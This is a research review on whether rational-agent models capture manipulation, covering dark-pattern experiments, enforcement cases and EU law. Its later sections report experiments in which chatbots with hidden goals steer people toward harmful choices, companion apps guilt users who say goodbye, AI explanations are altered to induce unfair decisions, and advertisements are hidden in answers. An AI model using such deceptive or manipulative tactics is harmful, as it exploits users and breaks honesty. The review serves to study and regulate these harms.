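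An experimenter could separate bias from reasonable learning by telling participants that each option has exactly 25 rewards. Under the rule-of-thumb schedule, a rational person who had collected all 25 rewards from the target would know it had none left and choose the other option for the remaining 75 trials, giving a target share of 25%. If people who understood the rule still chose the target 70% of the time, a belief in steady reward rates couldn't explain it.

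Measured influence depends on which rational model the analyst uses. If the model assumes people already know the true average payoffs, measured influence is zero, whether those people are biased or not. If it assumes a Bayesian who has to learn the payoffs, it could capture the whole effect or even overpredict it. As with information leakage, part of the undercount may come from leaving out what people learn, rather than from assuming they learn it well.

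### Altering the explanation that comes with advice

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin applied a similar method to AI advice. Each participant judged 15 cases in one of four tasks: whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a text is biased, or whether a comment is toxic. Each case came with an AI recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each fact or word had contributed to the recommendation.

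Li and Yin first trained a small network to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. This step used 42 to 80 participants per task, and the network predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly. They then adjusted the scores in the explanation until the network predicted the decision they wanted. They kept the recommendation the same and penalised scores that no longer added up in its favour.

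The aim was to make people's decisions unfair. In the income task, for instance, the altered explanations pushed people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners. Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing error rates between groups. If people wrongly judged 30% of low-earning men to be high earners, but 10% of low-earning women, the gap in false positives would be 20 percentage points.

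Compared with two standard kinds of explanation, the altered ones significantly widened the gap in false positives for income and reoffending (p < 0.05). They also widened the gap in false negatives for biased texts (p < 0.01), and the evidence for toxic comments was weaker (p < 0.1). Li and Yin give the sizes of these gaps only in charts, and the significance levels don't show how many decisions changed. In each of the three tasks with a clear effect, they report it for only one of the two error rates.

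The researchers conclude that people generally failed to detect anything wrong, but they didn't ask participants whether they had noticed a manipulation, so the study doesn't show how many did. Participants instead rated the explanations on qualities such as usefulness and transparency. They rated altered and standard explanations similarly for the most part, although people judging toxic comments trusted the AI system less after seeing altered explanations than after seeing one of the standard kinds. Similar ratings are consistent with people noticing nothing, but someone could also find an explanation useful while doubting parts of it.

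The altered scores are false information about why the system made its recommendation. They could mislead a rational person who trusted them, and Li and Yin didn't measure by how much. Their experiment is therefore weaker evidence about cognitive biases than the two-option tasks, where every reward was real. A measure that counts information could record at least some of the influence if the analyst knew what people believed about the explanations.

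The method can also help people decide well. When Li and Yin chose the target decisions by combining human and AI judgements, the altered explanations significantly improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. *Position* (2025) argues that robustness tests of AI-assisted decisions should account for human responses like these. It adds a timing-based attack that exploits the way people act in sequence.

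### Small stakes and unfamiliar options

These experiments involved tiny sums of money. RaCaS participants won about 25 cents on top of a 40-cent fee, and those who split their choices fairly evenly earned only about 3 cents more than the rest. For so little money, following an easy pattern may be more sensible than searching for something better. Neither RaCaS nor Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments varied the stakes, so they don't show whether larger rewards would weaken the effect.

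Participants also had no prior reason to prefer either option, which probably made them easier to steer. In the Boltzmann model, a shift in apparent value that raises one person's chance of choosing the target from 50% to 70% would raise the chance of someone who started at 5% to only about 11%.

Evidence about nudges, which change how a choice is presented in order to influence it, is another reason for caution. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the average effect of nudges at d = 0.04 after correcting for unpublished failures, whereas the effect of RaCaS was 1.16. They accept that RaCaS may work less well outside the laboratory. But they chose many of its details arbitrarily, and suggest that an optimised version could steer people further.

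## Dark patterns: interface experiments and enforcement cases

Online sellers can run experiments on millions of customers to learn how to steer their choices. Some of these experiments produce dark patterns, interface designs that lead users to make choices that serve the provider and that they would not otherwise make. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, write that these designs typically exploit cognitive biases. A rational-agent model leaves those biases out. But many dark patterns also mislead customers or waste their time, and a rational-agent model can account for both.

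### Sorting designs by what a rational model records

The table sorts six designs by what each changes for a rational customer. An effect is "visible" here if it would appear in a rational-agent model.

| Design | Example | What it changes for a rational customer | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Price goes up tonight", when it doesn't | Belief about the cost of waiting | Yes |
| Obstacle | Joining takes one click and cancelling takes six | Cost of cancelling | Yes |
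| Loss wording | "You will lose your benefits" | Nothing, if the customer knows what cancelling means | No |
| Preselected default | A ticked box for travel insurance | The effort of one click | Barely |
| Price anchor | A $90 plan that almost nobody buys, listed above the $10 one | Nothing, if the customer knows what the service is worth | No |
| Repeated prompts | The same offer after nine refusals | A few seconds per prompt | Barely |

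A false statement about a price doesn't change the true price, so a model that assumes rational customers captures the statement's influence only if the analyst models what they believe.

Many designs belong in more than one row. A crossed-out "original price" of $90 that the company never charged is both an anchor and a lie. A pre-ticked box may work because people take it as a recommendation, can't be bothered to clear it, or don't notice it and so are mistaken about what they are buying.

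The noisily rational model also fails to predict how people respond to some price comparisons. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* describes a study in which the behavioural economist Dan Ariely asked 200 students to pick a subscription to *The Economist*. Half chose between web access for $59 and print plus web for $125, and 32% picked the combined plan. The other half could also choose print alone for $125. Nobody did, but 84% picked the combined plan.

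In the Boltzmann formula, a new option adds a term to the denominator without changing the existing numerators, so it can only reduce the existing options' shares. The model therefore predicts at most 32% for the combined plan, 52 percentage points below the actual figure. Information leakage could explain part of the gap, since a student who sees print alone at $125 might conclude that the combined plan is a bargain. The students also weren't spending their own money.

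### Mild and aggressive designs

Luguri and Strahilevitz offered nearly 2,000 American adults an identity-theft protection service of doubtful value and let them believe the offer was real. With plain buttons to accept or decline, 11.3% accepted. In a mild version, the accept button included the word "recommended", and declining took an extra screen whose wording made refusal sound careless. Acceptance rose to 25.8%. An aggressive version added screens that people had to wait through and a confusing final question, and 41.9% accepted.

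The additions in the aggressive version are mostly of the visible kind. Waiting takes time, and a confusing question gives people false beliefs about what a button does. These additions account for 16.1 of the 30.6 points by which the aggressive version raised acceptance. The other 14.5 points come from the mild version, which combined an extra screen with loaded wording, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

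A further experiment tested the designs separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles worked best. Loaded language and claims about what other people do had moderate effects, and messages telling people to act immediately had none.

In both experiments, raising the price made no clear difference to acceptance when the screens contained dark patterns. If people had been choosing at random, β would be close to 0 and about half would have accepted, but in the mild version only a quarter did. People may have decided without looking at the price. Some may also have reasonably disregarded it because they could cancel during an initial free period.

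The aggressive version annoyed people and the mild one didn't, so a company that worries about its reputation has a reason to prefer mild designs. A model that assumes people are rational is more likely to miss those designs.

### Fees revealed at checkout

Ticket sellers often reveal mandatory fees only at the end of a purchase, a practice known as drip pricing. StubHub, a ticket resale site, tested it on several million US visitors in August 2015. A random half saw full prices from the start, while the other half didn't see the fee of about 15% until checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice*.

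Visitors in the late-fee group spent about 21% more. They were 14% more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought spent 5% more and tended to choose seats nearer the stage.

Mistaken beliefs explain part of this. Late-fee visitors were 19% more likely to click on a ticket, but 45% less likely to complete the purchase once they reached checkout, as one would expect if the fee surprised them. But everyone saw the full price before paying. Blake and colleagues describe a customer who would choose a $100 ticket if the site showed full prices. If the total unexpectedly comes to $115, they could go back and pick an $87 ticket, which costs about $100 with the fee. A rational customer would do that unless searching again took too much effort. Other customers may keep the ticket because giving up a seat they have already picked feels like a loss.

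The experiment doesn't separate loss aversion from search costs, and a rational model can include only search costs. It does give a rough idea of how much of the effect comes from people not knowing about the fee. Revealing the fee late raised spending by 21.5% among new visitors and by 15.1% among people who had visited at least ten times. If the frequent visitors already knew about the fee, ignorance of it would account for about 6 of the 21.5 percentage points. That estimate is weak, because frequent visitors may differ in other ways and the gap between the two groups is within the margin of error.

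A German cinema got a different result when it hid a surcharge for 3D films until checkout. Blake and colleagues report that, among more than 34,000 customers, more people started to buy tickets but more also dropped out, so sales didn't change. A rational model predicts this when backing out takes no effort. Backing out was also easy on StubHub, but comparing hundreds of differently priced seats takes more work than choosing a film, and that extra work could explain why only StubHub's sales rose.

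An analyst who relied on revealed preference and looked only at final purchases would wrongly conclude that visitors who were shown fees late cared more about live events and good seats. The site had formed the two groups at random, so their preferences should have been similar.

### Cookie banners and repeated prompts

Websites use cookie banners to ask for permission to track visitors. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) compared six versions using a browser extension that 563 Americans installed. The extension showed a randomly chosen banner when a participant first visited a site and, where it could, passed the answer on to the site. Participants began with 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week.

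The baseline banner listed settings, "accept all" and "reject all", in that order and in the same style. During ordinary browsing, participants accepted all cookies on 61% of these banners, rejected them on 14% and closed 22% without choosing. The table shows how other designs changed these shares, in percentage points.

| Change to the banner | Outcome | Assigned sites | Ordinary browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
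| "Reject all" hidden in the settings | Rejections | −17.8 | −9.4 |
| "Accept all" hidden in the settings | Acceptances | −46.4 | −42.7 |
| "Accept all" moved to the top | Acceptances | +2.0 (not significant) | +3.8 |
| "Accept all" at the top, other buttons greyed out | Acceptances | +3.5 | +3.1 |
| "Reject all" moved to the top | Rejections | +1.4 (not significant) | +2.0 |

Hiding an option had the largest effects. It makes the option harder to choose, so measures that assume people are rational can detect these effects. Those measures would miss the effects of order and colour, which change neither the effort of choosing nor the information people have, but these moved choices by at most 4 points.

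A model that assumes rational people can still get the size of a visible effect wrong. Farronato and colleagues found that people spent 7.3 seconds on the baseline banner and that an extra click increased this by more than half. At $36 an hour, the average US wage they use, the extra time is worth about 4 cents. Hiding "reject all" cut rejections during ordinary browsing by about two thirds. If the extra time were the only reason for that drop, most people who reject cookies when it is easy would have to value doing so at no more than a few cents. Some people may care that little. Others may not have realised that the settings page let them refuse, or may have cared but clicked whatever was in front of them. An analyst can't distinguish these groups by using the same clicks to infer how much people value privacy. In the 2026 version of *Designing Consent*, Farronato and colleagues conclude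 that friction dominates people's preferences in these decisions.

A default can work through a mistaken belief, as when people close a cookie banner. Most US sites treat closing as acceptance, but 52% of participants thought it meant rejection. The average participant accepted all cookies on 54% of banners and closed 26%, so a site with the usual default would track people fully on about 80% of these visits. After accounting for what people thought closing did, Farronato and colleagues estimated that only 62% or 63% intended to accept. A rational model can capture this gap of roughly 17 points only if the analyst asks people what they believe.

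Other experiments had mixed results. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) tested eight consent pop-ups. According to *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* (2022), the study had 40 participants and found that hiding the opt-out behind the first screen raised acceptance by about 22 points. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) varied defaults, visual emphasis and obstacles separately across eight made-up news sites. Most participants agreed to every request regardless of design. Defaults and obstacles did change people's choices when the designs were reversed to favour privacy, so the original designs may have had little effect because acceptance was already too high to rise much.

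Defaults can have far larger effects than colour or order. Deceptive Design reports that Chile's consumer protection agency tested consent screens on more than 70,000 people, and that switching tracking off by default raised refusals by 86 percentage points. In the Boltzmann model, the smallest shift in value that could produce such a change would take refusals from 7% to 93%. It equals

2 × ln(0.93 / 0.07) / β ≈ 5.2 / β.

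Even with β at 10 per dollar, which would make people very sensitive to small sums, this comes to 52 cents, many times the cost of a click. Effort alone therefore probably doesn't explain the effect, though some of it could come from people who took the default as advice or didn't notice it.

The evidence that people give in to repeated prompts is weaker. Farronato and colleagues showed some participants a banner at most every 10 minutes and others at most every 60 minutes, and found no significant difference between the two groups' choices. But these banners came from different sites, so the experiment didn't test what happens when one company keeps asking someone who has already refused.

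Giving in to such a company can be rational. Suppose a customer would lose $2 by accepting an offer, and each refusal takes 7.3 seconds, worth about 7 cents. If accepting would avoid ten more prompts, it saves only about 73 cents of the customer's time, so a rational customer keeps refusing. If it would avoid 30, it saves about $2.20, which is more than the $2 loss, so accepting is rational. A model that assumes rational customers therefore captures the influence of very persistent prompts, but not of a tenth prompt that works because the customer is tired.

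### How large the missing effects are

Research on nudges also estimates effects that a rational model would miss. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43, which would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 69%. Maier and colleagues then corrected the same data for unpublished null results and estimated d = 0.04 (interval 0 to 0.14), the figure Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite. That would raise the share from 50% to only 52%.

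*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids selective publication by including every trial run by two large US nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

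These averages include the effects of reminders and simpler letters, which a model that assumes rational people might partly count, so they don't measure biases alone. A British test comes closer to doing so. According to Deceptive Design, the government showed more than a million people one of eight pages inviting them to register as organ donors. On the standard page, 2.3% of visitors registered. On the most effective page, which asked whether they would accept a transplant if they needed one, 3.2% did. Although the question gave no new information about organ donation, it raised registrations by 0.9 percentage points, or more than a third.

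Commercial designs may have larger effects than the average nudge. The US nudge units rarely changed defaults, which often have the largest effects, and a company can test dozens of wordings and keep the one that earns the most. Even so, this evidence makes the 13 points in the cancellation example look high for wording alone. A measure that recorded zero would still miss an effect of 1.4 points, which would be small for any one customer but would keep another 140,000 subscribed among 10 million people who reached a cancellation page.

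### Goodbyes and guilt in chatbots

Chatbots can apply similar tactics in conversation. In May 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, published a taxonomy of them, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026). It examines how dark patterns from other digital products carry over to chatbots, especially those that offer company or emotional support. Developments Today's *Researchers argue chatbot manipulation deserves its own design vocabulary* reports that the researchers identified 37 patterns and examined ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Replika and Character.AI. They argue that memory, human-like cues and emotional responses can shape behaviour in ways that a ticked box can't.

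Unlike a taxonomy, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) measures how much one tactic changes behaviour. The study examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners. Around 40% of the time, the chatbot replied to the goodbye with a message that might keep the user talking. Some messages made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user was about to miss.

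The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. People who received a manipulative reply to their goodbye engaged up to 14 times as much afterward as those who received a neutral one. The multiple is large partly because people normally write very little after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra conversation.

A rational model can explain some of the curiosity. If a chatbot offers to show the user a picture, staying another minute may be worthwhile, and if the picture doesn't exist, the offer was a false statement. A guilt appeal is harder to classify. Someone who believes the chatbot will be lonely has a reason to stay, even if the belief is false. Someone who knows it is software and stays anyway has learned nothing relevant, so a rational model would show no influence. The experiments don't show how many people were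 in each position.

Anger poses a different problem for revealed preference. A user who writes back to complain about being held up spends more time in the app, and an analyst who treats time as a sign of preference would conclude that the user wanted to stay. In De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

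### What enforcement cases reveal

Court cases can show which designs companies have chosen to keep. In June 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership programme, without proper consent and made it hard to leave. According to the complaint, cancelling took six clicks across four pages with fifteen options, and staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Business Insider had reported in 2022, based on internal documents, that cancellations fell by 14% at one point after Amazon introduced the process.

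Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers. Shortly before the settlement, the judge had ruled that Amazon broke the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms of Prime.

A model that assumes people are rational can explain most of the alleged conduct. Late disclosure leaves people with mistaken beliefs, and a long cancellation process makes leaving take more time and effort. But the settlement also requires a clear button for declining Prime, and the FTC says that Amazon may no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The label states a real consequence of declining, and a customer who already knows about it learns nothing from the label. The FTC therefore restricted one design whose influence a rational model would largely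 fail to capture.

Other cases also concentrate on deception and obstacles:

- Farronato and colleagues note that the FTC fined Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, $245 million over designs that led to accidental purchases.
- Canada's Competition Bureau fined Ticketmaster $4 million in 2019 over misleading late fees, as *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021) reports.
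- StubHub switched its whole site to late fees after the 2015 experiment. Deceptive Design records that the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued the company in August 2024 over hidden fees and countdown timers.
- Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?* describes an FTC case against the payday lender AMG, in which a court ruled against confusing descriptions and hard-to-leave renewals without using the term "dark pattern". The Supreme Court later set aside the financial award for unrelated reasons.

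The enforcement record is weak evidence of how common each design is. A regulator can prove that a statement was false or count the clicks needed to cancel, but showing that customers stayed because of a particular phrase requires an experiment, and the company usually holds the data. Enforcement probably undercounts influence through biases for much the same reason that rational models do.

### The average consumer in EU law

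The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to make the "average consumer" take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken. This is a counterfactual test, like the comparison between two cancellation screens. The average consumer is EU law's version of the rational person, someone "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If such a person always chose rationally, loss wording would never change their decision, so it would never be prohibited under this test.

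The bank Compass Banca offered customers personal loans together with insurance unrelated to the loans. Italy's competition authority fined it for an aggressive practice, partly because presenting the two products together could make the insurance seem compulsory. An Italian court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the average consumer is the perfectly rational person of classical economics or someone with limited rationality, who may be influenced by framing.

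The Court answered in November 2024, in case C-646/22. It kept the definition of the average consumer as well-informed and observant, but held that this definition allows for the possibility that cognitive biases impair a person's decisions. It also held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together isn't always an aggressive practice. An authority must show that the practice is likely, in the particular case, to materially distort an average consumer's behaviour, not just that framing effects exist in general.

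This standard resembles the approach that the experimental evidence supports. Wording that carries no information can now count as influence in law, but the authority needs evidence about the actual screen. An experiment showing that loss wording changed 13% of decisions would be relevant. However, the Court didn't set the percentage of customers who must be affected before the average customer counts as affected.

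### The AI Act and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's AI Act also uses a counterfactual test. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, and it doesn't require a false statement, so in principle it can cover influence through cognitive biases.

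The harm requirement excludes much of this kind of influence. Losing $2 a month by keeping a subscription is hardly significant harm, and it is unclear whether many such losses would count together. The Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that it will prevent harm from long chatbot conversations in which each message seems insignificant. He adds that telling users they are talking to an AI system may not help, since there is some evidence that such labels increase trust.

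The European Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) explains that the Act would replace the 2005 directive but keep its structure, and would explicitly ban dark patterns. The Commission estimates that manipulative tactics cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. The estimate doesn't separate losses caused by lies from losses caused by exploiting biases.

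Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists bans on fake scarcity and drip pricing, which affect what customers know, and measures to make cancelling easier, which reduce the effort involved. A rational model can account for both information and effort. The article also lists bans on shaming people who decline an offer and on pre-ticked boxes, whose influence such a model would mostly miss. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains that the practices on the proposal's list of dark patterns would be unfair in all circumstances. An authority would therefore not have to measure how anyone responds to them. It would need such evidence only for unlisted designs that fall under the general ban on manipulative interfaces.

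The proposal has separate rules for features designed to keep people using a product. Adults would get the right to switch off autoplay, some notifications, rewards for frequent use and "features simulating interpersonal relations", a phrase that could cover companion chatbots. Companies could not offer these features to minors. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak called it a "historic mistake" to give adults only an opt-out, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Research on defaults supports her concern, because many people never change a setting even when it takes one click.

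As of early December 2026, the Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the member states can change it and have set no timetable for adopting it.

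## Experiments with conversational AI: facts or biases

Suppose the subscription company replaces its cancellation page with a chatbot instructed to keep people subscribed. The page holds only a sentence or two, but the chatbot can keep arguing for as long as the customer replies. It could tell a customer that twelve new series arrive next month, or that they will feel foolish for leaving. A rational-agent model can account for the effect of the first message, which is evidence of what the service is worth, but not the effect of the second.

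A measure that assumes rational people could capture most of a chatbot's influence if the chatbot persuades mainly by supplying claims, but could miss most of it if the chatbot persuades mainly by exploiting biases. Experiments with real people offer some support for each possibility, but many measure only the total persuasive effect, not how much claims or biases contributed to it.

### A hidden goal, with and without psychological tactics

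In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people each made three hypothetical decisions with a chatbot's help. Half chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one over the user's budget and a cheap one with recurring fees, and the harmful responses to emotional problems included blaming oneself.

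All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's scores on a personality test. A neutral version aimed to help the participant. A manipulative version had the hidden goal of steering the participant to one harmful option. A third version had the same goal plus a list of eleven psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency. Participants rated every option out of 10, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

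The table shows how often people's favourite option changed. A harmful shift means moving from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: shift towards the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
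| Emotional problems: shift towards the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden goal raised harmful shifts by about 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems. Both effects are 0.68 on Cohen's h, a standard scale for comparing two proportions, which is fairly large. The list of tactics made no significant difference for either. But each manipulative group made only 114 purchase decisions, and a rough 95% interval for the list's effect on them runs from a 14-point decrease in harmful shifts to an 11-point increase, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

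This null result doesn't show that the chatbot relied on facts. Even without the list, it had instructions to consider the user's emotions and the weaknesses linked to their personality before choosing a strategy, so it may have found the same tactics by itself. Sabour and colleagues break down the replies of the version with the list. For purchases, it tried to create pleasant associations with the harmful option in 30% of replies, drew attention away from the option's drawbacks in 23%, used charm in 14% and invented information in only 4%. Most replies therefore used tactics that add little or no evidence, although the breakdown doesn't show which replies changed people's minds.

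A rational model could still explain part of the effect, because participants didn't know about the chatbot's hidden goal. Someone who believes that an assistant is neutral has good reason to give weight to its recommendation, and people often followed the neutral chatbot to the good option. An experimenter could measure how much of the effect depends on this mistaken belief by telling half the participants the chatbot's goal. Even without being told, 13% of those who used the manipulative chatbot and 29% of those who used the version with tactics mentioned signs of influence in open comments about the purchases, compared with nobody in the neutral group.

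### Counting manipulative cues

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical $1,000 (or its local equivalent) between two invented investment funds, or compared two invented food supplements.

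A third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments. Another third talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions not to deceive people or make up information. The final third talked to a chatbot that also had instructions to use specific manipulative cues. The table shows how many people changed sides, among those who initially leaned against the option that the cards or chatbot promoted.

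| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot with a hidden goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Participants' financial decisions changed less. In the investment study, 52% of those who read the cards risked a bonus payment on their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% of those who used the two chatbots. In the policy study, 12% of card readers and 15% of chatbot users offered part of their bonus to a campaign group, but the difference wasn't significant. Results also varied by country, and the Indian sample differed from the British or American one in 22 of 24 comparisons.

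Akbulut and colleagues distinguish efficacy, how much people's beliefs and behaviour change, from propensity, how often the model uses manipulative cues. They counted eight kinds of cue from El-Sayed and colleagues' work on persuasion, including appeals to fear or guilt, pressure to conform, and "othering" (blaming or disparaging an outside group). In the policy conversations, 8.8% of the chatbot's replies contained at least one cue when it had only a hidden goal, rising to 30.3% when it was told to use them. Although the rate of cues more than tripled, the share of people who changed sides rose by only about 3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The hidden goal alone had raised that share by 14 points compared with the cards.

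The evidence that the cues worked is stronger on the other topics. On supplements, telling the chatbot to use the cues raised the share of participants who changed sides by 14 percentage points. It also made people significantly more likely to strengthen an investment preference they already had. But on supplements, the chatbot with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards, perhaps because built-in safeguards on health topics made it repetitive, which participants complained about. The extra instructions may therefore have helped only by making the chatbot more engaging. If they also left out the ban on made-up information, false claims could explain some of the difference.

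People were less likely to move the chatbot's way in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged an outside group or raised doubts about other sources of information. These are correlations, with no correction for the number of cues and outcomes tested. A chatbot might appeal to guilt only when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped. The cue counts are also noisy, because they come from another language model's labels, which were right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a deliberately difficult set.

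A low count of cues would not rule out cognitive biases either, because the eight cues don't include anchoring, loss aversion or a neutral choice of frame. Several of them, such as false promises, work by giving people false beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues, like El-Sayed and colleagues, count misrepresentation as manipulation. A rational model can account for the effects of misrepresentation, so the tactics that count as manipulative are not the same as the ones such a model misses.

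### Summaries and advertisements

A language model can also influence people without being asked to persuade them. UC San Diego's article *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI-written summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, though the article calls it a 32% increase.

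The researchers picked summaries with extreme changes in tone, so the average summary probably has a much smaller effect. According to UC San Diego, 26.5% of summaries changed the sentiment of the original. Even if all those changes had been as large and favourable as the ones in the experiment, and the other summaries had no effect, the average increase would be about 8 points.

The 26.5% figure also depends on the model and the text. In replies to peer reviewers of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), the researchers give rates of 26.5% and 27.8% for two models summarising Amazon reviews, and 42% and 46% for the same models summarising news interviews. An earlier set of models averaged about 22%. GPT-4o-mini assigned the sentiment labels, and one reviewer objected that a single label oversimplifies a text with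 both praise and criticism. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, called the purchasing experiment a pilot study.

Alessa and colleagues describe the change in sentiment as framing. Pure framing doesn't change the evidence, but a summary has to omit some of it. If a review praises a headset's sound but complains that it broke after a month, and the summary mentions only the sound, even a rational shopper will think better of the headset. An analyst using a rational model could measure that influence by comparing the facts in the two texts. The model would miss only the effect of tone, which an experimenter could isolate by giving both groups the same facts in different words.

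Advertising in a chatbot's answers adds a commercial motive. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its replies, using 179 participants. People had trouble spotting the advertisements and preferred answers that contained hidden ones, though this doesn't show that they would buy the products. Someone who knew that a company had paid for a recommendation would have reason to discount it, so hiding the payment withholds useful information.

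### Information compared with other strategies

The most extensive evidence that conversational AI persuades through facts comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

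The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. A basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinions by 8.3 points. A prompt to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than any other strategy. Two well-known psychological approaches did significantly worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader invites people to talk through their experiences and listens without judging them. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.4 points on average.

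Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade people more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models whose developers had trained them extensively for conversation.

These results count against the idea that chatbots persuade through cleverly chosen psychological strategies. They reveal less about the biases that a rational model leaves out, because moral reframing may give people a relevant reason to change their minds, and none of the strategies described tests the effect of an irrelevant anchor or of wording the same fact as a gain or a loss. The experiments also randomised the prompts rather than the claims, and a model told to supply evidence may sound more confident or knowledgeable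 as well as making more claims.

One result suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of several possible replies would shift opinion most, and had the chatbot send that reply. Among open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the gain. The 0.3 figure comes from a different comparison, and the selected claims may have been better. But the procedure resembles the adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments, which learned to exploit whatever worked on people without needing a theory of why.

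### Speed, length and the number of claims

A later set of experiments changed the amount of information more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.

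The researchers then made the AI match the debaters' speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points and its advantage over the strongest human group, debaters who had since been coached, disappeared. Factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Conversations had as many exchanges as before, so it hadn't lost its advantage by losing people's attention.

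People's ratings of the slower AI fit the view that information matters. Scores for the strength of its arguments and for how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as scores for feeling understood or enjoying the conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer differed significantly.

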